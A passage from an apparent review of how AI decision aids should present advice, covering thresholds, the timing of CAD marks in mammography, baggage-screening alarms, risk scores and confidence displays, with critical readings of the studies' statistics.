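Each cut should mark the point where a different action becomes worthwhile. Under the rule for binary flags, the smaller an action's burden is compared with the harm of a miss, the lower its cut can be. A recall burdens the patient, so it belongs with the highest cut. Asking a second radiologist is much less of a burden and could start at the middle cut, while looking for a few more seconds could be worthwhile from the lowest.

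Before settling on the cutoffs between levels, a department should examine how its reviewers handle cases just below them. The level understates risk most for these cases, and a reassuring label may lead a reviewer to stop searching too soon.

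## When to show the advice: at once, after a first judgement, or on request

A department that has chosen a flag, a score or a set of levels still has to decide when to show it to reviewers. The advice can be on the screen from the start, appear after reviewers give a first answer, or stay hidden until they ask for it. Researchers have studied timing less than they have studied thresholds, and the two most direct comparisons differ on which procedure is best.

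### Three procedures and the reasons for them

Suppose again that the aid has marked a dense patch near the edge of a mammogram. If it shows its advice at once, the box is already there when the radiologist opens the image. She reads the image only once before deciding, and she is unlikely to overlook anything the aid has marked. But a bright box captures attention, and she may search the rest of the image less, as Drew and colleagues' volunteers did when they looked for a T among Ls.

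If the advice comes after a first judgement, the radiologist searches the plain image and records an answer before the aid's boxes appear. She then confirms or changes her answer. Radiologists call this using the aid as a second reader. Her first search is independent because she does not yet know whether or where the aid has placed a box. However, she may search carelessly the first time because she expects the aid to catch what she misses, or she may stick to her first answer when a correct box contradicts it.

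In one kind of on-demand display that researchers have tested on radiologists, the radiologist clicks on a patch of the image that worries her, and the aid shows its mark for that place if it has one. She gets the advice while she is weighing up a doubt, and she never sees false marks in places that did not worry her. However, the display cannot help her find a cancer she has not noticed, because she has no reason to click there. Another version works on whole images. After she gives her answer, the software gives her the option of seeing the marks, which can reveal a cancer she overlooked, but only if she chooses to see them.

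### Radiologists who click on a suspicious spot

Samulski, Hupse and colleagues built a workstation on which readers clicked on a location to see an older CAD system's output (*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, 2010). If the system had a mark there, the mark's outline appeared in a colour between yellow and red, with a malignancy rating. Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with experience of reading mammograms read 120 Dutch screening cases, with and without the aid. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that radiologists had missed at the original screening.

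The readers marked suspicious places and rated each from 0 to 100. The researchers then calculated the share of cancers that each reader located correctly, averaged over criteria at which she would recall no more than 10% of healthy women. They also tested a formula that averaged each reader's rating with the aid's rating for the same place, without letting her see it:

| | No aid | On-demand display | Ratings combined by formula |
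|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The nine readers' overall improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but most of it came from the non-radiologists. Three of the four radiologists improved and one got worse. With only four people, the test Samulski and colleagues used could not have given a p-value below 0.125 even if all four had improved. Three of the radiologists would have done better with the formula than they did by clicking, which suggests they did not make full use of the ratings.

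Reading time hardly changed, at 84.7 seconds per case without the aid and 85.9 with it. The radiologists took slightly longer with the aid, 72.8 seconds instead of 70.0 (p = 0.02), but the extra time is worth it if the gain is real.

The display limited how many marks the radiologists saw. According to the click records, they left on average 305 of the 546 false marks (56%) unopened. They also left 6 or 7 of the 41 correct marks unopened and did not report those places themselves, so the aid could not help them there. Samulski and colleagues had set a low threshold, which allowed two false marks per image rather than the 0.5 they describe as typical for prompts, because they expected readers to tolerate false marks better if most stayed hidden.

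The display showed nothing where readers had not clicked, so the improvement must have come from better judgements about places they had already noticed. This fits the evidence from Nishikawa's team that radiologists often dismiss correct prompts, since a rating can help when they have seen a cancer but misjudged it. But Samulski's experiment compared the on-demand display only with no aid, so it cannot show that the display was better than ordinary prompts.

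*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared prompts with an on-demand display. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 digital mammograms, 80 of which contained a cancer, once with each format. The study measured performance by the partial area under a curve of correctly located cancers against false alarms, limited to false-alarm rates of up to 20%. This area rose from 0.57 without an aid to 0.62 with the on-demand display (p = 0.009), but did not change with prompts.

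The best evidence from radiologists in favour of advice on request comes from a comparison that varied more than timing. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the prompts were outlines without scores, whereas the on-demand marks came with a suspiciousness score. In the laboratory, coloured rings that showed the strength of the evidence worked better than plain rings even though both appeared immediately, so the score alone might explain part of the gain from on-demand advice. A fair test of timing would show the same scored marks in both conditions.

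The p-value also compares the on-demand display with unaided reading, not with prompts. The readers recorded their findings before they activated the prompts, so Hupse's study compares advice on request with advice after a first judgement and does not test advice that is visible from the start. Health Imaging reports that the effect varied widely among the 12 readers. More experienced readers did better without the aid and gained little or nothing from it.

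### Students who could choose whether to look

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, changed only the timing of the marks. The task, the plain red boxes, and the shares of correct, misplaced and missing boxes were the same as in her earlier experiments on over-reliance. About one box in five was correct. Each of the two experiments had 20 untrained volunteers, mostly students, who read 1,000 mammograms with each procedure, 100 of which contained a cancer.

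In the first experiment, the box was either visible from the start or available after a first answer, when the software asked the volunteers whether they wanted to check the aid. In the second, it was either visible from the start or always shown after a first answer:

| | Procedure | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | At once | 26% | 30% |
| | On request | 32% | 17% |
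| Second experiment | At once | 29% | No reliable difference |
| | After a first answer | 21% | |

The volunteers in the first experiment asked for the advice on only 34% of trials. They saw few of the correct boxes, which explains the extra misses, and few of the false ones, which explains the drop in false alarms. They asked about as often when the image contained a cancer (39.9%) as when it did not (34.5%, p = 0.28), so they were not singling out the images where they most needed help.

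When reviewers asked for advice and saw a false box on a normal image, they raised more false alarms than they did with boxes visible from the start. This could mean that people trust advice more when they request it. But they may also have asked about images that already looked suspicious, where a false box would be more convincing no matter when it was shown.

Kunar interprets the low uptake as a preference for relying on one's own judgement, but tedium is another possible reason. Volunteers had 1,000 images to get through, and each request added another screen and another answer. Kunar excluded one volunteer who answered 82.5% of the on-request trials in under a fifth of a second, and discarded 14.3% of the other volunteers' data, mainly because of implausible response times. A radiologist with a patient's health at stake has more reason to request the advice, but may also be in a hurry.

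### What a first answer changes

The volunteers in the second experiment always saw the advice, so uptake cannot explain why they missed fewer cancers when the boxes appeared after a first answer (p = 0.003). The benefit came mainly from images with a misplaced box, as one would expect if a visible box distracts people from searching elsewhere. Timing made no reliable difference on images without a box. When the box surrounded the cancer, the volunteers missed more cancers if it appeared after their first answer (11%) than if it was there from the start (6%). Kunar suggests that some of them stuck to a first answer of "no cancer" even when the box was right.

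She explains the benefit for misplaced boxes differently. The volunteers took 1.25 seconds on average for their first answer and 0.52 seconds for their second, so they can hardly have searched the image again. She thinks they saw the box, assumed that the aid had found something they had missed, and changed their answer to "present". If so, part of the improvement was over-reliance that happened to produce correct answers. The volunteers did not have to point to the cancer, so someone who answered "present" because of a misplaced box on normal tissue would have scored a hit without finding it. But if people had become readier to follow any box, they should also have raised more false alarms when a box appeared on a normal image. They did not (p = 0.64), which counts against her explanation.

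Whether a first answer reduces misses overall depends on how often the aid is right about targets. In Kunar's experiment, it cost 5 percentage points on correctly marked cancers, which made up 60% of the total. If her overall rates of 29% and 21% cover all cancers equally, the volunteers missed about 64% of the other cancers when the boxes came first and 36% when they came second, a gain of about 27 points. The gain and the loss then balance when the aid correctly marks a share s of the targets such that

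5 × s = 27 × (1 − s), so s ≈ 0.84

If the overall rates are instead simple averages of the three kinds of trial, the gain on the other cancers is about 14 points and the break-even share is about 74%. Either way, with an aid that correctly marks 90% of cancers, as good older CAD systems did, reviewers would miss two or three more cancers per 100 if they gave a first answer before seeing the aid's marks than if they did not. This calculation assumes that reviewers respond to a better aid as Kunar's volunteers responded to hers, which is doubtful. Still, her result cannot be assumed to hold for a more accurate aid.

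### Why d′ did not change

Kunar calls her signal detection results puzzling. In the second experiment, average d′ was the same with both procedures (p = 0.85), but the criterion was more lenient when the boxes came after a first answer. With d′ unchanged, fewer misses should come with more false alarms, yet Kunar found no reliable increase in false alarms. If the false-alarm rate had started at 20%, for example, raising the hit rate from 71% to 79% with the same d′ would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 28%.

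This is partly because two opposite effects cancelled out. When the boxes appeared second, d′ was somewhat lower on images with a correctly placed box and somewhat higher on images with a misplaced one, though neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.09 for both). Kunar thinks the misplaced boxes account for most of the fall in misses.

The z scale adds to the effect because it stretches differences between percentages near 0 and 100. A fall in the hit rate from 94% to 89% lowers z by 0.33, and a rise from 50% to 63% raises it by the same amount, so the two cancel out in an average. The volunteers could therefore miss fewer cancers in total without any change in average d′.

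This does not explain the results for the criterion, which are also odd in the first experiment. Kunar reports a stricter criterion when the boxes were visible from the start than when they were available on request. But the volunteers missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms with visible boxes, which normally indicates a more lenient criterion. Calculating the criterion, c, from her overall rates gives −0.06 with visible boxes and +0.24 on request. She calculated c separately for each kind of trial, which can give a different result from pooled rates. Misses and false alarms are a safer basis than c for comparing the procedures here.

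### Why the studies disagree about advice on request

Hupse's radiologists did better with advice on request than with prompts after a first reading, while Kunar's volunteers did better with the prompts. Kunar offers several reasons for the difference. Cancers were present in 40% of Hupse's cases but 10% of Kunar's, and people search differently when targets are rare. Some mammograms also appeared more than once in Hupse's study, which can make a search easier.

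The evidence on prevalence is mixed. In *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020), students looked for a T among distractors, with targets in either 50% or 10% of the images. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes the two experiments. In the first, 30 students saw the aid's marks on the image and were much less likely to find a target that the aid had missed, especially when targets were rare. In the second, 31 other students saw the aid's advice in a text box only after they had selected a location. The aid gave a small but significant benefit when targets were rare and none when they were common, and its misses no longer affected the students' performance.

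Low prevalence does not seem to explain why advice on request failed in Kunar's experiment, because it did not fail for Drew's students, and targets were equally rare in one of their conditions. Kunar rightly points out that Drew and colleagues compared each display with having no aid, not with the other displays. She also notes that their students earned points for good results, which may have encouraged them to use the aid. Her volunteers had no such incentive.

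How often reviewers ask for the advice is probably the more important difference, and it may depend on what they have to do to get it. Kunar's volunteers had to reopen an image they had already answered, and then saw only a plain box or nothing. Samulski's radiologists clicked on a spot they were already examining and got a rating. They opened 273 marks on average, more than two per case. In an early conference report on the same kind of display, Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues (2008) counted 13.6 clicked locations per case. These counts are not directly comparable with Kunar's 34% of trials, but they make it hard to argue that people generally refuse to ask for advice.

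Letting reviewers click to reveal the aid's marks does not guarantee a benefit. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, tested 42 non-experts who looked for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in artificial images. Participants could click on a location to reveal any mark the aid had there. The aid had marks for 90% of the clusters and an average of two false marks per image. Participants found 67.3% of the clusters without the aid and 65.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. False alarms did not change reliably either.

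This is because the median participant opened only 15 of the 36 correct marks. Radiologists can use structures in real breasts to judge where cancers are likely, but the artificial images had no such structures, so participants had little idea where to click. An on-demand display does little to help people who cannot already pick out the suspicious places.

The participants also clicked on about 100 places where the aid had no mark, and they reported a cluster at only 1% to 4% of them, depending on the display. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that participants took the absence of a mark as reassurance. That is sensible when the aid marks 90% of targets, but it could also lead to omission errors when advice is shown on request. A reviewer who clicks on a faint cancer and sees no mark may dismiss a correct suspicion.

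When marks appeared only on request, participants opened 10 or 11 false ones and reported a target at about 68% of them. In an earlier experiment, in which all marks appeared after a first search, participants saw 48 false marks and acted on only 14%. That works out to about seven false marks followed in each case. Hiding the marks seems to have reduced how many false ones people saw without much changing how many they followed. The calculation is rough, because different people took part and some of them had already reported the place before clicking on it. Still, the low number of false marks seen does not by itself show that on-demand displays reduce over-reliance.

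Du-Crow and colleagues also tested a mixed procedure on 43 other participants. The location marks stayed hidden, but half of the images had a visible score from 1 to 10 for how likely the image was to contain a cluster. Participants spent longer on images with high scores and raised over a third more false alarms on those scoring above 7, but did not find reliably more clusters. Hiding the location marks does not keep the first search independent if the screen also shows an overall score from the start.

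### Does a second look make the first one careless?

The earlier experiment, *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019), tested whether people search less carefully when they know that an aid will check the image afterwards. Fifty-two non-experts looked for clusters in 100 artificial images with an aid and 100 without. When they had the aid, they searched each image once before seeing its marks. Eye tracking of 48 of them showed that they covered less of the image in this first search than when they had no aid (p < 0.001).

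The less thorough search did not clearly lead to more misses. With the aid, participants found more of the marked clusters, and the number of unmarked ones they found did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). They may have skipped areas where they were unlikely to find anything, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest loss, since the aid left few clusters unmarked.

Kunar's findings are compatible with Du-Crow's, although Kunar argues that hers contradict the objection. Her volunteers missed fewer cancers when the boxes appeared after a first answer than when they were there from the start. But she did not test volunteers without boxes, whereas Du-Crow compared a first search before advice with a search by people who would get no advice at all. A reviewer could search less carefully than she would alone and still do better than if the boxes were there from the start. The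 safety-net effect is therefore a reason to expect a smaller benefit from advice after a first judgement, but not a reason to show the advice at once.

In many studies of older CAD, radiologists read each case, recorded an answer, then saw the marks and answered again. Researchers counted the difference between the two answers as the effect of CAD. If expecting the marks made the first reading worse, this method counts cancers that the radiologist would have found working alone as benefits of CAD. Separate sessions with and without CAD, like Samulski's, avoid the problem.

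American regulators made the second-reader procedure part of the approved use of older CAD. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before seeing the CAD marks, and not to disregard findings that CAD had left unmarked. These requirements address the two main risks, that a visible mark steers the first search and that a missing mark leads the radiologist to drop a correct suspicion. In Florence, radiologists who had already read the images still dropped suspicions about unmarked cancers, so reading the images first does not ensure that radiologists meet the second requirement. Because these requirements concerned older CAD, a department with a newer program should check which reading order the manufacturer's instructions specify.

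### An alert only when the aid disagrees

Second-reader software usually shows all its marks, most of them false, after the radiologist's first reading. It could instead show an alert only when the radiologist has cleared a case that the software rates as highly suspicious. Chorev, Shoshan and colleagues (2020) proposed this kind of safety net for breast screening in *The Case of Missed Cancers*. Radiologists in the German PRAIM study (2025) used AI software with such an alert, which appeared when their negative reading conflicted with the AI's result.

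This could work with a much higher threshold than ordinary prompts need, as the example aid shows. Suppose a radiologist with a d′ of 2 recalls 2% of healthy women. In 10,000 cases with a prevalence of 1%, she misses 52 of the 100 targets and correctly clears 9,702 non-targets. If the alert appears only when the aid's score is above 3, and the aid's evidence is independent of hers, it will appear for 16 of the missed targets and 13 of the non-targets, so more than half of the 29 alerts will be correct. With a threshold of 2.0, it would appear for 36 of the missed targets, but only 14% of the 257 alerts would be correct. Real aids and radiologists tend to miss the same faint cancers, so a hospital should expect fewer useful alerts than this.

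An alert that appears only a few times in a thousand cases gives the radiologist little chance to get into the habit of dismissing it. It is also more informative than an ordinary box, because it means the aid has strong evidence against her reading. This could make her reconsider a mistake or follow the aid when it is confident but wrong. The alert can lead her to recall a woman she had cleared but not to drop a needless recall, so it cannot reduce false alarms.

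A screening programme with such an alert should count how often it appears, how often radiologists accept it and how many accepted alerts lead to a cancer diagnosis. These counts measure what the alert adds to the first reading. They do not measure whether radiologists read less carefully because they expect the alert. Testing that requires a comparison with people who read without it.

### Matching the procedure to the problem

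Showing the advice at once makes most sense when reviewers tend to overlook targets they would recognise immediately if they looked at them. The aid should mark nearly all targets, because reviewers are likely to search unmarked places less. Its marks should also be right often enough not to waste reviewers' time. Showing the advice at once also suits work that leaves no time for a second look. It is a poor choice for beginners whose aid makes many false marks, like the residents in the Munich aneurysm study, who looked at the marks first.

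It is better to show the advice after a first judgement when the aid misses a fair share of targets and reviewers are competent without it. Kunar recommends this as the default in all clinical settings. A test on 20 volunteers with plain red boxes can't support so broad a recommendation, but it is reasonable where a misplaced mark would be a serious distraction. Departments that adopt it have to deal with reviewers who stick to their first judgement. Kunar suggests that a third person could review cases in which marks appear after the first reading. With older CAD, which put several false marks on most examinations, that person would have to review nearly every case. The extra review is feasible if the aid shows only strong disagreements.

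An on-demand display works better when reviewers notice the targets but misjudge them, which seems to be common with masses on mammograms. It also makes a low marking threshold more tolerable, since most false marks stay hidden. Reviewers should be able to click on a location while examining it and see a score, because a plain box only shows that the aid marked the same spot. The evidence for on-demand display comes from systems that show scores, so a hospital that hides plain boxes behind a click cannot expect the same result.

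Samulski and colleagues suggest that the software finish by showing the most suspicious marks that the reader has not opened. This would cover cancers the reader never noticed, but the software would have to be very selective. Their radiologists left an average of 305 false marks unopened, along with 6 or 7 correct marks on places they had not reported. If the software had shown all of these at the end, only about 2% would have been correct, even though a third of the test cases contained a cancer.

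## Applying the findings outside medicine

A result from radiology applies to another job only if that job shares the features that produced the result. Six features matter most, and an organisation can check all of them before it chooses a format.

### What has to match

How often a flag is right depends on the prevalence of what it is meant to detect. Cancer is rare among people who attend breast screening, so findings from screening are a poor guide for a fraud team whose cases are mostly genuine fraud.

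Reviewers also need a way to check a case without the aid. Boxes that were nearly all false still helped Kunar's volunteers, who could recognise a cancer at a glance, but a radiologist often can't be sure even after looking.

Teachers who grade essays and social workers who rate a family's risk don't have to search for a target. Findings about how a box on an image draws reviewers' eyes therefore don't apply to them, but findings about reviewers copying a suggested category might.

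When people find out about an aid's errors, they learn how far to trust it. A programmer may discover faulty code within seconds of running it, but a radiologist may wait years to learn of a mistake. Time pressure also limits how much of a display anyone can use. In Melbourne, radiologists who had 25 seconds per X-ray did best with the shortest advice.

How to interpret a gain in accuracy depends on the reviewer's skill relative to the aid. If the aid is right more often than she is, a display that makes her follow it more often will usually raise her accuracy, even if she gets no better at spotting its errors. The same display will usually lower her accuracy if she is the better judge.

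Two jobs show how differently these features can combine:

| | Baggage screener | Person checking a language model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Real bombs are extremely rare; fake threats raise prevalence to 2–4% | Errors, at a rate that depends on the model and the questions |
| Independent check | A hand search, within minutes | A source, a calculation or a test run, if one exists |
| Task | Search, then judgement | Mostly judgement, with some search in long answers |
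| When errors come to light | At once for fake threats, rarely for real ones | Anywhere from seconds later to never |
| Time | Up to 15 seconds at many airports | Usually up to the person |
| Skill relative to the aid | Varies with the kind of threat | Often lower, which may be why they asked |

The baggage screener's job is much closer to radiology. It has one advantage over radiology, because airports project pre-recorded images of weapons and bombs onto the X-rays of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this gives screeners frequent feedback they would otherwise lack.

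Someone who checks a language model's answers is in an unusual position because the answer is both the advice and the thing she must check for errors. If she follows wrong advice, she accepts a wrong answer. Unless she looks elsewhere, she has no separate image or file to compare the answer with. The prevalence of errors also changes with every new model. Better models make fewer errors, but checkers may be more likely to miss those that remain if they behave like Kunar's volunteers, who missed far more cancers when cancers were rare.

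### Red frames on baggage X-rays

Explosives detection systems draw a red frame around any part of a bag that might contain explosive. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 98 professional screeners on 384 simulated X-rays. Sixteen of these (4.2%) showed a bomb built into a laptop or another electrical item. One group saw the electronics in separate trays, without the detection system. A second group saw the trays with the system. A third also had the system but saw the electronics inside packed bags, where bombs are harder to recognise.

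The aid framed 12 of the 16 bombs but also 34 harmless images, so 26% of its frames marked a bomb. The experimenters told the screeners the aid's hit and false-alarm rates and let them practise with feedback.

| | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs that screeners reported | 58% | 46% |
| Harmless images with a frame that they reported | 13% | 8% |
| Unframed bombs that they missed | 60% | 82% |

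The screeners distinguished true frames from false ones to some extent, as Nishikawa's radiologists did, but they still ignored about half of the true ones. The same team had found this in an earlier study, *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), which tested 122 screeners with aids of varying reliability. When about 30% of the alarms were right, screeners ignored roughly half of the true alarms on difficult targets. This is good evidence that professionals outside medicine also dismiss correct flags when most flags are false.

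Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses in the bottom row to over-reliance on a missing frame, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks because many of those bombs were hard to find anyway. Based on the table, the aided group with trays found about 54% of all bombs. The unaided group found significantly fewer, so it missed more than 46%. If the unframed bombs were about as hard to find as the rest, the missing frames can explain at most 14 percentage points of the 60% miss rate. For electronics in bags, there was no unaided group for comparison.

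The aid also did not affect how well screeners found guns and knives, which it did not mark. In Drew's experiments, by contrast, marks made people search less of the image and miss unmarked targets. Perhaps the screeners kept searching because they could not rely on a system that detects only explosives to find knives. That could change as airports introduce AI that detects a wider range of prohibited items, a trend that Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) describe in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*.

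Huegli and colleagues recommend that staff search every framed bag instead of letting the screener overrule the frame on screen. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect, assuming that a hand search always finds the bomb and that screeners treat unframed images as before:

| | Bombs stopped | Harmless images sent for a search |
|---|---|---|
| Trays, screener decides | 54% | 9% |
| Trays, staff search everything framed | 85% | 18% |
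| Bags, screener decides | 39% | 4% |
| Bags, staff search everything framed | 80% | 13% |

The extra searches improve discrimination, raising d′ from about 1.4 to 1.9 for the trays and from about 1.5 to 2.0 for the bags. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested screeners from two international airports. They also found better detection when the machine's alarm determined the outcome, though with slightly more false alarms.

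This policy works at an airport because a hand search is quick and settles the question. A breast-screening programme could not copy it with older CAD, because it would have to recall most healthy women. The policy also requires an aid with a tolerable false-alarm rate, and not every system has one. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* gives counts for 33,819 security images that an expert checked. By these counts, the detection model found 96% of the images that inspectors should have stopped, while the inspectors found 90%. But the model also flagged 20% of the harmless images, compared with 5% for the inspectors. The inspectors' d′ was therefore higher, at about 3.0 against 2.6. The counts include no item that both missed, so both hit rates may be too high. Inspectors like these have more to contribute than the screeners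 in Huegli's simulation.

Every aided screener in that simulation saw the same kind of red frame, so the simulation cannot show whether another format would have worked better. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compares three formats for subway security: a two-state alarm, a staged alarm and an automatic decision.

### Risk scores in public services

Child-welfare hotlines offer rare evidence from real decisions. Call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation, and some agencies give them a computed risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied one such tool after a fault had caused some of its inputs to be miscalculated. The workers used the tool without following it blindly, and the wrong scores had less effect because workers could override them.

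They could do this because the correct information about a family's history was still in the data system. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that people may treat a hypothetical call in a laboratory differently from a real allegation, which makes the field evidence valuable. But the study covers only one tool and its errors, so it cannot show that one format is better than another. It does support keeping the underlying facts available to reviewers, whatever format the score takes.

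Judges who see a risk score for a defendant can also read the file, but they never learn how someone they detained would have behaved if released, so they learn little from experience about when the score is too high. They also don't search for a target as radiologists do, so the radiology findings most likely to apply to them are those on calibration and on copying a suggested level.

Content moderators can usually check a case by reading the post, but they may have only seconds. If a platform shows them only posts that its software has flagged, harmful posts will be much more common in their queue than on the platform as a whole, so they have less reason to start dismissing flags. However, they will not see the harmful posts that the software missed. Changing the format of the flags cannot help them catch those posts, but lowering the threshold for flagging or adding a random sample of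 unflagged posts to the queue could.

### Percentages, frequencies and keywords

Experiments with lay people have varied the format more systematically. In Cao, Liu and Huang's *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), 50 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed cancer. The task was medical, but the participants were closer to ordinary users of an app than to radiologists. Each saw 15 photographs, three of which showed a cancer, and the AI judged 12 of the 15 correctly.

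Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer in one of four formats. The first had no confidence information, the second gave the AI's raw confidence as a percentage, the third gave a calibrated percentage, and the fourth gave the calibrated figure as frequencies. Instead of "72", for example, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

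| Format | Switched to the AI's wrong answer after disagreeing with it |
|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequencies | 12 of 21 (57%) |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72). With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction, but it does not support the idea that a confidence figure protects people from wrong advice.

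The frequencies did have one effect, since only the people who saw them switched more often when the program was more confident (p < 0.001). This may be because people understand frequencies better than percentages, as psychologists have often argued. It may also be because the wording uses the confidence figure twice, first for how many images the AI would call benign and then for how many of those would be benign. For an exactly calibrated program, a confidence of 95% becomes 95 and about 90, while 72% becomes 72 and about 52, so the gap between strong and weak advice is much wider in the second number than in the percentages. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

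Participants responded to the program's confidence, but this didn't prevent over-reliance because the program was sometimes wrong with high confidence. Two of its three wrong answers had raw confidence of 94% and 82%. In one of these two cases, it labeled a cancer benign after 86% of participants had first judged the case correctly. People who follow confident advice more readily will give up correct answers in such cases.

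A larger experiment found no effect of format. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) asked people to search a map of 2,000 social media posts for signs of an epidemic in a fictional city. Of the 392 people in the analysis, 307 had a program that learned from their choices and suggested ten more posts at a time. It displayed each suggestion as a plain dot, a confidence percentage, the most influential keyword, or the keyword with the percentage.

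The format did not reliably affect how many suggestions people used or how often they accepted an irrelevant one. Wrong acceptances were very rare in every group, so no format could have reduced them much. Irrelevant suggestions made up 1.5% of those accepted in the easy version of the task, where 36% of posts concerned illness, and 3.0% in the hard version, where 9% did.

The low rate of over-reliance makes sense because people could read a whole post by moving the cursor over it, and they didn't need a percentage to decide whether someone was complaining of a fever. Making suggestions this easy to check probably prevents more commission errors than any display of confidence. It doesn't help people find relevant posts that the program never suggested, and the over-reliance measure left those posts out.

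### Explanations for puzzles and for arguments

The value of extra information also depends on the kind of problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested two kinds with science and engineering students. For each kind, the experimenters chose ten hard questions, six that the AI answered correctly and four that it got wrong.

In one set, students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The 20 students without AI got 24.6% right. Four other groups of 20 saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a percentage for each option, a heat map or a written explanation. They got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences between formats. When the AI was wrong, students with percentages found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those with written explanations. The differences between the four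 groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

The two kinds of advice also came from different models, so the comparison is partly between those models. The explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025 that newer systems have long since overtaken, while the percentages came from a network trained on such puzzles.

The percentages contained more information than the students used. A simple rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its top percentage was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the student's. The rule was correct 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students themselves. The researchers devised it afterwards and tested it on the same responses, so the gain may be overstated. But it resembles Samulski's result, where a formula made better use of the aid's ratings than most of the radiologists did.

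The other set came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and required students to analyse short arguments. Eighty students saw answers from ChatGPT-5 in four formats:

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and percentages | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
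| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanation did better both when its answer was right and when it was wrong. This is one of the few results in which a format seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers can check the steps in an explanation of a logical argument against the text, but a written description of a pattern of shapes is hard to compare with the picture. The percentages helped little because the model often gave very high ones to its wrong answers.

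The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Only four questions had wrong advice, and the flaws in those four explanations may have been unusually easy to see. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error recovery as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Follow-up comparisons support the accuracy result, so it is the more reliable of the two. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

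### Splitting the advice by source

Many AI systems now combine several kinds of input, such as photographs and text, into a single answer. Showing reviewers what each input suggests might prompt them to look more closely when the inputs disagree. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars.

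Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, and had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car. They saw photographs and technical details, along with an overall verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts had set the correct answers. Half of the participants saw only the overall verdict. The others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. Half of each group also received written explanations.

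The experimenters chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether the two separate verdicts agreed or disagreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right in this set of cars.

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |

Both changes were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.040). The separate verdicts made participants more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was right, but no better at judging it. If accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, d′, which measures the ability to tell right advice from wrong, was about 0.31 with the overall verdict and 0.30 with the separate verdicts. The criterion, which is lower when people accept advice more readily, fell from −0.36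 to −0.51.

Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.074). Any such gain depends on how good the AI is. If a share a of its advice is right, the change in accuracy is

4.9 × a − 6.1 × (1 − a)

which is positive only if a is above about 55%. With a less accurate AI, the same display would have made people worse, unless they noticed its errors and became more cautious. A company that measured only accuracy could thus approve the display with one model and not realise that it had become harmful with another.

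The effect came entirely from cars on which the separate verdicts agreed. On those cars, the display reassured reviewers, who accepted right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing, so the display did not make reviewers more cautious.

Participants had reason to trust verdicts that agreed, because two agreeing sources are often better evidence than one. Nobody told them that this was untrue here, and they got no feedback from which to learn it. But the separate verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, which is easy to overlook when a screen presents them as two opinions. People might learn to use disagreement in a system where it does predict errors. The experiment included only eight cars with wrong advice for each kind of trial, so the exact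 size of the effect may depend on those cars.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree. That would remove the misleading reassurance, but their data give no reason to expect it to help people catch errors. They also suggest telling users what a disagreement means for reliability, which seems more promising if the developer has measured it.

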